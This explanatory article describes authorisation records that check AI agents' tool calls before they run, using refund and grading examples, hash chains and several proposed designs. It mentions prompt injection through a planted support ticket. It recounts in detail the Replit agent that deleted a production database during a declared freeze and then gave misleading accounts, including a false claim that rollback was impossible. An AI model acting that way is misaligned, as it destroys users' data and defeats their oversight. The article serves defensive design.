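# Execution-time authorisation records for AI agents, and how they differ from policy documents and logs

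## How an AI agent acts and who permits it

An execution-time authorisation record is a signed, searchable record of one decision about one action that an AI agent has proposed. The decision is to allow the action, refuse it, or hold it, usually until a person has reviewed it. Software writes the record before the action takes effect. Organisations that let agents spend money or access customer data can use these records to find out, for example, what permitted a payment that turned out to be wrong. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) cites a KPMG survey from the same year in which 75 per cent of leaders at large enterprises named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents.

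An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent asked to prepare a quarterly report may read a customer database, fetch competitors' prices from the web, draw charts and email the result. Under Kaptein and colleagues' definition, the model decides which actions to take, how many and in what order while the system is running. The resulting sequence of steps is the agent's execution path.

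### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund of 480 dollars. The shop uses an AI agent that can look up orders, send messages and issue refunds. The shop's refund policy, a page on the staff website, allows refunds of up to 500 dollars for damaged goods and requires a supervisor to approve anything larger. This page is a policy document, which people read but no software checks when a refund goes out. The shop may have pasted the page into the model's instructions, which makes the model more likely to comply, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that such instructions cannot stop an action once the model has selected it.

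The model receives the customer's message with a list of the available tools and their expected inputs. It requests the order record, reads the result, and then proposes the refund as a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated parameters. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which a tool call has an identifier, the name of the tool and an input. Here the name might be "issue refund", and the input would hold the order number, the amount of 480, the currency and a reason code for damaged goods.

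When an AI agent requests a payment, the request itself doesn't move any money. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits the request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Authorisation records depend on this gap between request and execution, because the request can be checked before the operation runs.

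The simplest application forwards the call to the payment provider without checking it, and the provider confirms that the shop's account has the right to create refunds. That right is a permission, a standing grant that lets an identity use a kind of resource or operation, whatever the occasion. An administrator probably set it up months ago. Unless the provider applies limits of its own, the permission covers a refund of 4,800 dollars as well as one of 480.

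To check this refund, software needs rules in a form it can apply. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives such rules for almost exactly this case, as part of an open specification from the company APort Technologies. The request must include an amount, a currency and a reason code. The software then applies three rules, refusing the request if the amount exceeds the limit for a single transaction, if the currency is unsupported, or if the reason code is not on an approved list. A set of rules like this is called a machine-readable policy. Somebody at the shop has to derive it from the written page, and the two can end up different. In this example, the written page sends a 620-dollar refund to a supervisor, whereas Uchibeke's first rule would refuse it outright.

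The decision point is the component that applies the policy and returns an answer. Uchibeke's version checks, in a fixed order, whether the agent's credential is active, whether it lists refunds among the agent's capabilities, whether a policy for refunds exists, whether the agent meets the level of identity verification required by that policy, and whether any rule forbids the call. It refuses the call if a rule forbids it or if any of the other checks fails. A missing policy therefore blocks the refund, a behaviour engineers call fail-closed. If the call passes these checks but the credential has a flag requiring approval, the answer is to hold. As of March 2026, the specification included this outcome, but the reference software did not yet carry it out. Otherwise, the answer is to allow. No language model takes part, so the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer.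 With a limit of 500 dollars, the coffee-machine refund is allowed.

The enforcement point is the component that lets an action through or stops it, according to the decision point's answer. In Uchibeke's design, it is a hook, a piece of code that the agent's software framework runs before every tool call. The call waits until the decision comes back. Without the hook, customers would be paid even when the decision point returned "refuse".

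Once the decision is made, software writes and signs the authorisation record, and the call goes on to the payment provider, which moves the 480 dollars. The provider and the shop's application then each add a line to an execution log, a record of what a system did, written at the time or afterwards. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that traditional logs typically capture only events such as "payment executed", with no clear link to an approval. The result returns to the model, which sends the customer a message that the refund is on its way.

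### Digests, signatures and hash chains

Such a record may matter most to someone who reads it months later and has reason to doubt the people who kept it. Three techniques make it difficult to alter the record undetected.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If the data change, the digest changes, and with a good method nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same digest. Because even a stray space changes the digest, software first rewrites each request in a canonical form, a fixed way of writing it, so that equivalent requests yield identical bytes. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) shows three versions of one request to send an email. One lists the fields in a different order, and another has an extra space and an empty field. All three have the same canonical form and therefore the same digest.

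A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer keeps that key private and publishes a matching public key. Signing combines the data with the secret key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. If someone changes 480 to 48 in a signed record, the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true.

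Each record in a hash chain holds the digest of the record before it, so the chain reveals when a record is missing from the middle of a file, which signatures on separate records do not. For example, a simplified digest could be the remainder when 7 times the previous record's digest, plus the refund amount, is divided by 97. The first record uses zero as the previous digest.

| Record | Refund in dollars | Digest | Digest after someone changes 480 to 48 |
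|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 92 | 48 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | 120 | 4 | 79 |

Record 2 holds the number 92 as the digest of its predecessor. Anyone who recomputes record 1 after the edit gets 48, and the mismatch gives the edit away. To hide it, the culprit would have to recompute every later record as well and, if the records carry signatures, would need the signing key too. (The toy has only 97 possible digests, so different entries would often share one. SHA-256, the method in Uchibeke's sample credential, produces digests of 256 bits, and accidental matches are not a practical concern.)

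Descriptions of such systems often use the word "immutable", which in this field nearly always means tamper-evident, meaning that a later check can detect alteration. Fatmi uses the word, but the accompanying trace relies on a hash chain, which does not prevent anyone from overwriting a file. Each record in the chain has a field for the digest of the previous one.

### From the reference monitor to the decision point

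The idea of checking every action before it happens is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of a panel consulted by the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. The panel worried less about outside intruders than about users with legitimate access who write programs to reach other people's data.

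The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson pictures the list as a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

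These conditions are hard to meet, as Anderson showed with a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended this check, so the check did not always run. The operating system was also too large to count as the monitor itself, because a monitor must be small enough to test completely, and the system and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

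The same conditions apply to the shop's refund agent with little change. If the agent can reach the payment provider by a route that avoids the hook, the check does not always run, so Uchibeke lists correct calling of the hook by the framework as one of the design's assumptions. A language model that checked its own refunds would fail the third requirement, since nobody knows how to test a language model completely.

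In Anderson's account, one mechanism both checks and enforces. Later standards separated the two jobs. The terms "access decision function" and "access enforcement function" come from the access control framework in ITU-T's *Information technology* (1995), which is identical to the international standard ISO/IEC 10181-3. A glossary in The Open Group's *Authorization (AZN) API* (2000) reproduces the definition of the decision function, which applies policy rules to a request and may use, among other information, what it has retained from prior decisions. The 1990s design therefore already allowed some use of history, which is relevant to the argument over agents.

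*A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) uses the current names, enforcement point and decision point, in describing how network routers handle requests to reserve bandwidth. When a request arrives, the enforcement point in the router queries the decision point, then accepts or denies the request based on the answer. The decision point may be on a distant server, so one server can decide for many routers, but both components may also share a machine. The enforcement point must send the query even if the request contains no policy information, because otherwise a sender could escape control by leaving that information out.

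OASIS, a standards body, applied the same division to access control in general. Its *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is a language for machine-readable policies. The XACML glossary matches the decision point and the enforcement point to the two ISO functions. The draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps both points.

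### What agents change

In older business software, a programmer wrote the sequence of steps in advance. A reviewer could read the code and confirm that the refund function ran only after a supervisor had clicked "approve", and this held for every later refund. An agent chooses each step based on what it has just read. Kaptein and colleagues note that the same agent may take different paths on different runs of the same task, and they have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Agents also hand work to other agents. Some agents can write code to create a new tool that bypasses the controlled one, though Kaptein and colleagues add that most agents companies now use cannot do this freely.

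The text an agent reads may contain malicious instructions. In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer-service agent opens a support ticket in which someone has planted instructions, follows them, and discloses account data. In the shop, the complaint about the coffee machine could include a line directing the refund to a stranger's card. The agent's permission to issue refunds would still be valid. This is close to the Air Force panel's problem of the user with legitimate access, except that the agent's user and the shop may both be honest.

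AI agents often act with no person watching. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe agents that start consequential actions "without per-step human oversight". The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled" and states that a human with the ability to deny tool calls "SHOULD" always be in the loop. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than an obligation, so an application can conform to the protocol and still let an agent issue a refund without asking anyone.

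Fatmi argues that identity systems, logs and protocols cannot provide the missing check on individual actions, so agents need their own mandatory enforcement layer. Others would extend organisations' existing access control and audit. Kühlewind and Birkholz do this for audit by building on existing internet standards. Kaptein and colleagues argue against judging actions individually, because reading a database and sending an email can each be harmless but together leak data.

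## What an authorisation record contains

Permission to issue refunds does not settle whether a particular refund should be issued. *The Authorization Boundary* (Meyman, 2026) separates access authorisation, which checks who an agent is and what it may reach, from action authorisation, which requires evidence that a specific output complied with the policy version in force at the time. An authorisation record supplies this evidence about the action.

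In a related paper, Meyman defines execution-time authorisation as a deterministic layer that evaluates "canonicalized action instances against versioned policy and governed system state" before execution. "Deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same verdict, as in the refund example. The layer produces a verdict that others can recompute later, and an immutable artefact of the decision. The record must identify the policy version that applied. It also includes the system state, which covers facts outside the request, such as how much the agent has already refunded today.

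Meyman's definition is strict. If a supervisor refuses a refund on a hunch and software signs that decision before any money moves, the shop has an authorisation record in the broad sense, but it would not meet Meyman's conditions because nobody could recompute the decision.

### From proposal to record

Designs differ in detail, but most of them turn a proposed tool call into a record in roughly this order:

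1. The enforcement point intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. Software rewrites the call in canonical form.
3. Software computes the digest of the canonical form. From here on, the digest identifies the action.
4. The decision point applies the current version of the policy, together with any relevant state, and returns allow, refuse or hold.
5. Software signs a record containing the digest, the policy version, the decision and the time.
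6. The enforcement point checks that the call it is about to release has the digest in the record, and releases it only if the decision was to allow.
7. When the tool has finished, software records the outcome in an entry that points back to the decision.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters because if a machine crashes after releasing a payment but before recording it, the record may never be written. Uchibeke's reference software signs the decision before returning it, but writes the entry to the audit log afterwards, which takes about nine milliseconds. A crash in that interval could leave a refund with no log entry. Fatmi treats writing the record as part of the decision, which makes every action wait slightly longer.

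### Two decision procedures

The refund rules in the coffee-machine example come from Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport specification. The specification is named after the agent's credential, or passport, a signed document that lists what the agent may do and within what limits. The sample passport belongs to a research agent that may fetch web pages, read files and charge payments of up to 5,000 dollars each. The decision procedure runs its checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that determines the outcome.

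| Order | Check | Result | Code in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the passport inactive? | Refuse | "passport_" plus its status |
| 2 | Does the passport lack the capability? | Refuse | oap.unknown_capability |
| 3 | Is there no policy for the capability? | Refuse | oap.fail_closed |
| 4 | Is the agent's level of identity verification too low? | Refuse | oap.assurance_insufficient |
| 5 | Does any rule in the policy forbid the call? | Refuse | The rule's own code, such as oap.limit_exceeded |
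| 6 | Does the passport require approval? | Hold | oap.approval_required |
| 7 | None of the above | Allow | oap.allowed |

Every outcome of the authorisation check, including a refusal, produces a signed entry that records the agent, tool, parameters, decision and time. If the request is refused, the agent also receives a readable reason, such as "Amount $500 exceeds max_per_tx limit of $100", which it can pass on to the customer.

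The procedure stops at the first problem it finds, so each record contains only that one. If a suspended agent tries to refund 5,000 dollars, the record shows the code for the suspension, and an auditor counting attempts to exceed the limit will miss this one. The shop can't use the approval check in step 6 to send only its larger refunds to a supervisor. The flag that triggers the check is part of the passport, so the check holds every call that reaches it, whatever the amount.

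The procedure takes the tool call, the passport and the policy as inputs. Its rules may compare numbers and look up values in lists, but may not consult outside state. The sample passport nevertheless has a daily cap of 25,000 dollars. Checking that cap requires a running total, which would have to come from the call's context or another component.

Faramesh, Fatmi's system, takes state as an explicit input to its decision function, B(A, P, S). A is the action in canonical form, P is the policy and S is the state of the system, including counters, budgets and approvals. The function always returns "permit", "defer" or "deny", which correspond to allow, hold and refuse. An action may run if and only if the function returns "permit".

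Suppose the shop's policy caps an agent's refunds at 2,000 dollars a day. The agent has already refunded 1,400 dollars when it receives the request for a 480-dollar refund on the coffee machine. The new total would be 1,880 dollars, so the function returns "permit". An hour later, another 480-dollar request would bring the total to 2,360 dollars, so the function returns "deny". The policy is the same and the requests may be nearly identical, so an auditor who does not know the state, here the amount already refunded that day, cannot explain why only one customer got the money.

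In Faramesh, an action waits when the function returns "defer". If a supervisor approves it, software adds the approval to the state, S, and evaluates the function again. An approved refund can therefore still fail, for instance because the daily budget ran out while the refund was waiting for approval.

Each Faramesh record has seven fields: a sequence number, the digest of the action, the policy version, the digest of the state, the verdict, the time and the digest of the previous record. Fatmi intends these fields to support replay, which means evaluating an old action again without running the agent or the tool. The shop could use replay to find out how many of last month's refunds a $300 limit would have stopped.

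Replay needs the original action and state, because neither can be recovered from its digest. Fatmi states in one place that the record alone is enough, but elsewhere describes the lookup that replay requires, which uses the digests and version number to retrieve the full action, policy and state. An organisation that keeps the seven fields but discards the state can still detect tampering, but it cannot recompute a verdict that depended on the state.

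### The Permit and its Closure Record

*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a common format so that outsiders can check records from different systems. SCITT is a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, for signed statements about supply chains. Munoz, of the company Keel API, posted a first version in May 2026 and a revision in July. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are non-binding working documents that expire after six months.

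Munoz calls the authorisation record a Permit, even when the decision is a refusal. The table lists its main fields, with values from the draft's example and invented values for the coffee-machine refund.

| Field | Munoz's example | Coffee-machine refund (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: who is acting | An agent with an address ending in "agent/x123" | The shop's refund agent |
| Action | "chat.completions.create" | "refund.create" |
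| Resource: what the action uses | "example-llm" | The payment provider |
| Decision: "allow", "deny" or "challenge" | "allow" | "allow" |
| Policy and its version | "default-allow-policy", v3 | "refund-policy", v7 |
| Request digest | "a1b2c3d4…" | "c41f07…" |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:15:30 UTC | 3 November 2026, 09:12:04 UTC |

The draft's example authorises a request to a language model, which shows that the format covers more than payments. "Challenge" corresponds to "hold". Each Permit also has its own identifier and a second digest, the request fingerprint, which helps people find repeated requests. When one agent delegates work to another, the Permit for that work also refers to a parent Permit.

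The request digest binds the Permit to the canonical bytes of one request, so a Permit for 480 dollars does not match a request for 4,800. However, the required fields include no digest of the state. If the shop's policy has a daily cap, the Permit identifies the policy version but not the total the software used, unless the issuer adds that to the optional decision details. A minimal Permit therefore records less about the state than a Faramesh record does.

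After software sends an allowed request, Munoz requires it to produce a second signed document, the Closure Record. This contains three digests, one each for the request as sent, the provider's response, and the response that reached the client. It also contains the status, timing and accounting data. A refused request needs no Closure Record because nothing was sent.

Anyone with both documents can compare the digest of the authorised request with the digest of the sent request. If they differ, the two documents describe different requests. Keel's current software copies the second digest from the first, which limits what a match can show. The response digests help in a later dispute. If the payment provider denies confirming the refund, the shop can produce the confirmation it kept and show that its digest matches the one signed at the time.

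### A worked example with 120 grades

When an action needs a person's approval, the facts can change between the approval and the action. *Authorization you build*, a lecture for Emmett Witchel's course *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* at the University of Texas at Austin (2026), sets an exercise on this problem. An unsupervised course tool is ready to publish the grades of 120 students. Its proposal identifies the course and the assignment, and gives the number of students, digests of the roster and the score file, and an expiry time. After a person approves the proposal, one score changes. The lecture leaves the answer to the students, but most of it follows from the mechanism the lecture teaches.

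Suppose the tool prepares its proposal at 14:00. The proposal, called an intent in the lecture, has to state the exact targets, values and preconditions. The instructor reads the scores and approves the proposal at 14:05. At 14:08 a teaching assistant corrects one student's score from 71 to 76, and at 14:12 the tool is ready to publish. The digests below are illustrative and much shorter than real ones.

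| Part of the intent | At approval, 14:05 | At execution, 14:12 |
|---|---|---|
| Course and assignment | CS 378, midterm | CS 378, midterm |
| Number of students | 120 | 120 |
| Roster digest | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| Score-file digest | 9a04 | 3f77 |
| Grades already published? | No | No |
| Digest of the whole intent | d2b8 | 71e0 |

The approval contains the digest d2b8, the instructor's authenticated identity, the time of issue, an expiry time 15 minutes later, and a single-use random number (a nonce). It covers one exact set of 120 scores. A broader approval to publish the midterm grades would also have covered the corrected file, as well as a file in which a sorting error had moved every score down by one row.

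Just before publishing, the tool computes the digest of the intent again and gets 71e0, which does not match the approval, so it stops. A person comparing summaries could easily have missed the change, since there are still 120 students and the class average has moved by 5/120, about 0.04 of a point. The correction was right, but it needs a fresh approval because the instructor has not seen it. The tool reports why it stopped and what it found, and prepares a new intent. The instructor sees one changed row and approves again, with a new nonce and expiry time.

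The recheck must use current data. Many tools upload an exported copy of a gradebook. If the assistant corrects the gradebook but not the copy, the copy's digest still matches and the student receives the old 71. To prevent this, the tool must export the scores again at 14:12 or confirm that the gradebook has not changed since the export. It should also check the course system for the current roster and whether the grades have already been released.

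Rechecks cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list, and expiry limits the harm from those nobody listed. Suppose the tool hangs and restarts the next morning, after the department has postponed the release of all grades. No field of the intent mentions the department's timetable, so every recheck would pass, but the action would still be blocked because the approval expired at 14:20 the day before. Fatmi also allows a "permit" verdict to have a validity window, after which the software must evaluate the action again, and lets an operator revoke an unused verdict.

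The nonce covers a different case. Suppose no score changes and the tool publishes the grades at 14:12, but its connection drops before the confirmation arrives. At 14:14 the instructor notices that the grades went out under the wrong heading and withdraws them. At 14:16 the tool tries again. The score file matches, the approval is valid for another four minutes, and the course system correctly reports that the grades are not published. The second attempt is blocked only because the tool has already used the nonce.

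In the lecture's sample code, the host program authenticates the instructor and then writes the approval as data. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) goes further and requires the approver to sign with a key that only the approver holds. The signature covers the digest of the action, a reference to the policy, a nonce, the intended audience and the validity window. With this requirement, whoever runs the course tool could not create an approval in the instructor's name without the instructor's key.

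Once the grades are out, the tool completes a receipt:

- **Before execution:** the digests of the intent and of the state it relied on, the predicted effects (120 visible grades, 120 emails), and a way to undo or make up for them.
- **At execution:** the approver's identity and the nonce, the results of the rechecks, and the tool and credentials in use.
- **After execution:** the course system's identifiers for what it created, the effects observed, and the results of later checks and notifications.

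The entries up to the moment of release belong to the authorisation record. The remaining entries describe the outcome, as a Closure Record does, and should come from the course system rather than the agent. The lecture gives the example of an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025 during a declared change freeze. The agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but the data was restored.

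The exercise also requires a stop rule. One that fits the lecture is to publish nothing if any rechecked value has changed, the approval has expired, the nonce has already been used, or nobody is available to approve.

### Choosing the canonical form

All of these comparisons depend on which differences between two requests count. A canonical form is too loose if it drops a difference that matters, because different actions then get the same digest. *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the digest covers only the action name "wire" and leaves out the amount, currency and beneficiary. An approval for one transfer would then fit every other transfer.

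Omissions can be harder to spot. If two payment providers both offer a tool called "issue refund" and the canonical form leaves out the provider, an approval for one also matches a call to the other. Schrock therefore requires every tool call to name its target, even in a company that currently uses only one provider. Fatmi's example drops a trailing space from the body of an email, which is harmless, but the same rule would treat two passwords that differ only by a trailing space as identical.

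A canonical form is too strict if it keeps differences that do not matter, because the same action can then look new. For example, "1.50" and "1.5" are the same amount but produce different digests, as do two requests that differ only in calling a field "args" or "arguments". The software then refuses an action that a person has already approved, or asks the person again. It may also mistake a retried payment for a new one and send the money twice.

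Putting the fields in a fixed order and removing spaces is easy. But Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* that writing data out consistently does not establish that two requests have the same effect. Someone who knows the tool has to write rules for deciding when they do. One of Fatmi's examples gives "deploy" and "release" the same canonical form, but in some companies deploying means putting new software on the servers, while releasing means opening it to customers.

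Schrock proposes a public registry of action types, each with a list of required fields. For a payment, these are an amount, a currency, a digest of the beneficiary's account and an identifier for the payment instruction. The amount is text rather than a number because programming languages write fractional numbers differently. Whoever issues the request chooses "1.50" or "1.5" beforehand, and nobody changes it afterwards. In Schrock's scheme, a comparison of records in different formats can have three results: equivalent, not equivalent and indeterminate. Xu and colleagues reject a call if its meaning is ambiguous.

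Designers also disagree on whether time belongs in the digest. Munoz removes timestamps, tracking numbers and idempotency keys (labels that let a provider recognise a repeated request), so a request that the agent sends again after a timeout has the same digest as the original. *Action Reference* (Etcheverry and Ives, 2026) builds its identifier from the agent, the action's type and scope, and a timestamp, so a later attempt gets a new identifier unless it reuses the original time. Munoz also removes passwords and other credentials, so that nobody can use the digest to test guesses at them.

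### When two identical refunds are both due

Suppose a customer returns two identical coffee grinders from one order. Both arrived broken, so the shop owes two refunds of 60 dollars each. Both refund requests have the same order number, amount, currency and reason code, so their digests are also the same.

Fatmi uses the digest to remove duplicates. A single-use action runs only if the verdict is "permit" and the system has not yet marked the digest as consumed. This is sensible because agents often repeat a request when they don't know whether it worked, but in this case it leaves the customer 60 dollars short. In Fatmi's test of duplicate requests, each one received the same decision, so the agent could easily assume the second refund was paid and tell the customer so. The shop's records would contain one valid decision and one matching payment, with no sign of an error.

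Fatmi lets a policy exempt some kinds of action from single use. Exempting refunds would allow the second grinder's refund, but it would also allow a repeated request to refund the first grinder.

A better solution is to give each refund its own identifier. In *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), a retry of the same effect keeps its operation identifier, and a distinct effect gets a new one. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) computes an idempotency key from an identifier for the action and the digest of the request. Schrock's payment type requires an instruction identifier, while the general type for tool calls has an optional field for the occurrence.

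Say the shop's returns system numbers the two grinders R-17 and R-18. The agent requests a refund for R-17, gets no reply, requests R-17 again, and then requests R-18. The software refunds each grinder once. This works only if the numbers come from the returns system. If the model made them up, it might use a new number when it tried again, and the shop would pay three refunds.

A single approval can also lead to duplicate actions. Xu and colleagues describe an agent whose user has confirmed one transfer of 500 dollars. The software issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, receives a new token and transfers another 500 dollars. Each token was used only once, but the agent transferred 1,000 dollars on an approval for 500. Across 10,152 test runs, the researchers found that uncertain outcomes frequently led agents to repeat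 calls in this way.

Their remedy is a ledger that tracks the approval itself. Each entry combines the action's identity, the user's confirmation and a budget, the number of times the action may run. If the agent asks again with the same action and confirmation, it gets the existing entry rather than a new budget. For the two grinders, a supervisor could confirm each refund separately or give one confirmation with a budget of two. If the policy allows a refund automatically, there is no confirmation, so the entry would have to use the return number instead.

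The ledger marks each use as issued, then prepared, then committed. It saves the "prepared" mark before the software contacts the payment provider. If the machine crashes after that, the software finds the mark when it restarts and resends the request with the same idempotency key. The provider has to recognise the key and return the earlier result. Otherwise, the ledger still limits how many payments the software allows, but it cannot guarantee that the money moves only once.

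### Storing, searching and erasing

Munoz explicitly leaves the storage, indexing and querying of Permits to each implementer, so an organisation could follow the format and still be unable to search its records. Munoz's companion draft, *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), repeats a list of minimum audit fields from an earlier proposal. The list includes the agent, the party it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time, an identifier linking related events, any risk assessment, and any revocation. These fields and the earlier examples suggest questions that an auditor should be able to answer from the shop's records.

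| Question | What the records must contain |
|---|---|
| Which rules allowed this refund? | Request digest, policy version |
| What did agents do under version 7, which had the wrong limit? | Agent, policy version, time |
| How many refunds did the spending limit stop last month? | Decision, standard reason code |
| Who approved the refunds that were on hold, and how quickly? | Approver, times of the hold and the approval |
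| Which allowed actions have no recorded outcome? | A link from each decision to its outcome |
| Which old refunds would today's policy refuse? | The full action and the relevant state |
| Which refunds above 400 dollars went to this customer? | Amount and customer in readable form |

An auditor can answer the question about version 7 from a Permit's readable fields, but not the question about the customer, because the amount and the customer's name appear only inside the digest. An auditor who already has a copy of a request can compute its digest and find the matching Permit, but cannot search digests for amounts above 400. The shop therefore has to keep the requests as well, or add the amount to each Permit as a separate field.

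Standard reason codes let people count refusals without first having to interpret free text. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls on a separate machine from the agent. The gateway attaches a short structured reason to each decision, such as "role_not_in_allowlist:member" when a user's role does not permit a tool.

Finding a record and checking its integrity are separate tasks. To check a Permit in Munoz's design, software works through the hash chain from a signed checkpoint to the Permit's entry, so frequent checkpoints make the check faster. A successful check covers only the records the auditor received. If 15 refunds match a query but the shop returns only 14, all 14 will pass. To rule out such omissions, an auditor needs the whole chain for the period and has to run the search independently.

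Searchable records contain personal data, which a customer will eventually ask the shop to erase. Deleting a row would break the hash chain, so Kodathala stores the sensitive content, such as messages and tool arguments, in encrypted columns that the row's digest does not cover directly. The row's digest covers the decision, a digest of the content, the previous row's digest and a sequence number. To erase the data, the gateway empties the encrypted columns, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. Anyone can still verify the chain and confirm that a decision took place, but no one can read the message in that database.

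Some traces can survive erasure. The encryption uses one master key for the whole gateway, so whoever holds that key can still read an old backup of the database until someone erases the backup too. Reasons can also contain personal data. One of Kodathala's examples includes the path of a file that a user tried to open, and a path can contain a person's name.

The digest of the content also remains, and sometimes people can guess the content from it. Munoz warns about this for Permits. Someone who knows the order number and the layout of the shop's refund requests would need to try only 50,000 amounts to cover every refund up to 500 dollars, which a laptop can do in less than a second. Munoz recommends adding a random value, called a salt, or a secret key to the computation when confidentiality matters. If the salt is long and secret, and the shop deletes it along with the content, guessing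 no longer works. Until the shop deletes the salt, an outside auditor must get it from the shop to match a request to its digest.

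## How the record differs from policy documents, permissions and logs

A shop that keeps authorisation records will also have a refund policy on its staff website, a set of permissions and several execution logs. All four relate to what its agent may do, and they are easy to confuse.

| Artefact | Question it answers | Time of creation | Can it stop an action? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
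| Policy document | What should happen? | Before the agent starts work, with occasional revisions | No | Whether anyone applied it to a particular action |
| Permission | What may this identity do in general? | When an administrator grants it | Yes, if the action falls outside the grant | Whether a particular use of the grant was right |
| Authorisation record | Was this action allowed, under which rule, at that moment? | After the decision, before the action takes effect | Only if an enforcement point acts on the decision | Whether the action ran, and with what result |
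| Execution log | What happened? | During or after the action | No | Why the action could go ahead, and anything that never ran |

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an example of what a permission leaves out. The configuration of a law client's document agent lets it email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. An auditor who reads the configuration learns that the agent could have written to a newspaper, but not whether it did.

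An execution log shows that an action happened, but not how it came to be allowed. Suppose the payment provider's log shows a 480-dollar refund. Fatmi lists four possible causes of such an entry: a policy permitted the action, the policy was missing or too loose, a person approved the action after a hold, or enforcement failed. The entry looks the same in all four cases. An auditor can use authorisation records to tell them apart, but also needs the log to detect an enforcement failure, which appears as a logged payment for which the authorisation records show a refusal or no decision at all.

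A tamper-evident log can still omit why an action was allowed. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that keeps a tamper-evident history of what agents do on a person's own computer. Its entries include the actor, the type of action, the target and the content. The software also rejects actions outside the targets declared for the agent, so an entry implies that the action passed that check. But those fields don't explain why the agent was allowed to act on a particular file at a particular time.

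### The Replit deletion

The database deletion in the UT Austin lecture is a useful test of all four because the agent broke an instruction that existed only in words. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held live data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it many times. SaaStr, which published the fullest first-hand account, counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

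80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a later message in which the agent identified the command it had run as "npm run db:push". PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* includes the agent's account that this replaced the existing tables with empty ones. The data was restored from a backup. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin later described the app as a demo that held real data, and put the loss at around 100 hours of work.

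The freeze served as the policy document, although it consisted of chat messages. The deletion clearly went against Lemkin's instructions, but no software between the model and the database enforced the freeze. The day after he reported that the rollback had worked, Lemkin wrote that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps (quoted in The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs*, 2025). He added that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds later.

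Checking the agent's permissions would have revealed the danger in advance. Development and live use shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so an agent with access to the test data could also destroy the live data. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and Replit chose this remedy. Within days, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that development and live databases would be separated automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor keeps using the development database after an app goes live, so later changes there do not directly modify live data.

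The incident therefore supports careful permissions at least as strongly as it supports authorisation records. Permissions suit a freeze less well, though, because a freeze is temporary, so somebody would have to withdraw the agent's right to make changes and restore it afterwards. SaaStr doubted that Replit's fixes would truly enforce a freeze, since an agent confined to the development database can still rewrite the app's code.

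Replit could have produced an authorisation record only if it had a decision point that took the freeze as an input. If a rule had held every change to live data during a freeze until Lemkin approved it, the record would have contained the command, the database, the state of the freeze, the version of the rule and the decision to hold. If an enforcement point had acted on that decision, the data would have remained in place and Lemkin would have found a request waiting for his approval. In an advisory deployment, the decision point gives a verdict but the action can go ahead regardless, so the data could have been deleted despite the recorded decision to hold.

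To apply such a rule, software also has to recognise the command. "npm run db:push" contains neither the word "delete" nor the name of the live database, so a filter that searched for either would have let it through. The software would have to work out which database the command was about to change, and how, before deciding whether to allow it.

An execution log from the database server could have shown when the tables disappeared and which credential the command used. Instead, Lemkin had to ask the agent. It first told him that the database "appears empty" and that something must have happened since his last login, and it confirmed the deletion only when he asked directly. SaaStr's explanation that the agent "panicked" when it saw empty query results repeats the agent's own message. The model wrote that message after the event, and it may be no more reliable than the agent's false claim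 that a rollback was impossible. Replit presumably had its own logs, and NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", but no server log would have shown whether Lemkin had lifted the freeze.

### Recording decisions instead of actions

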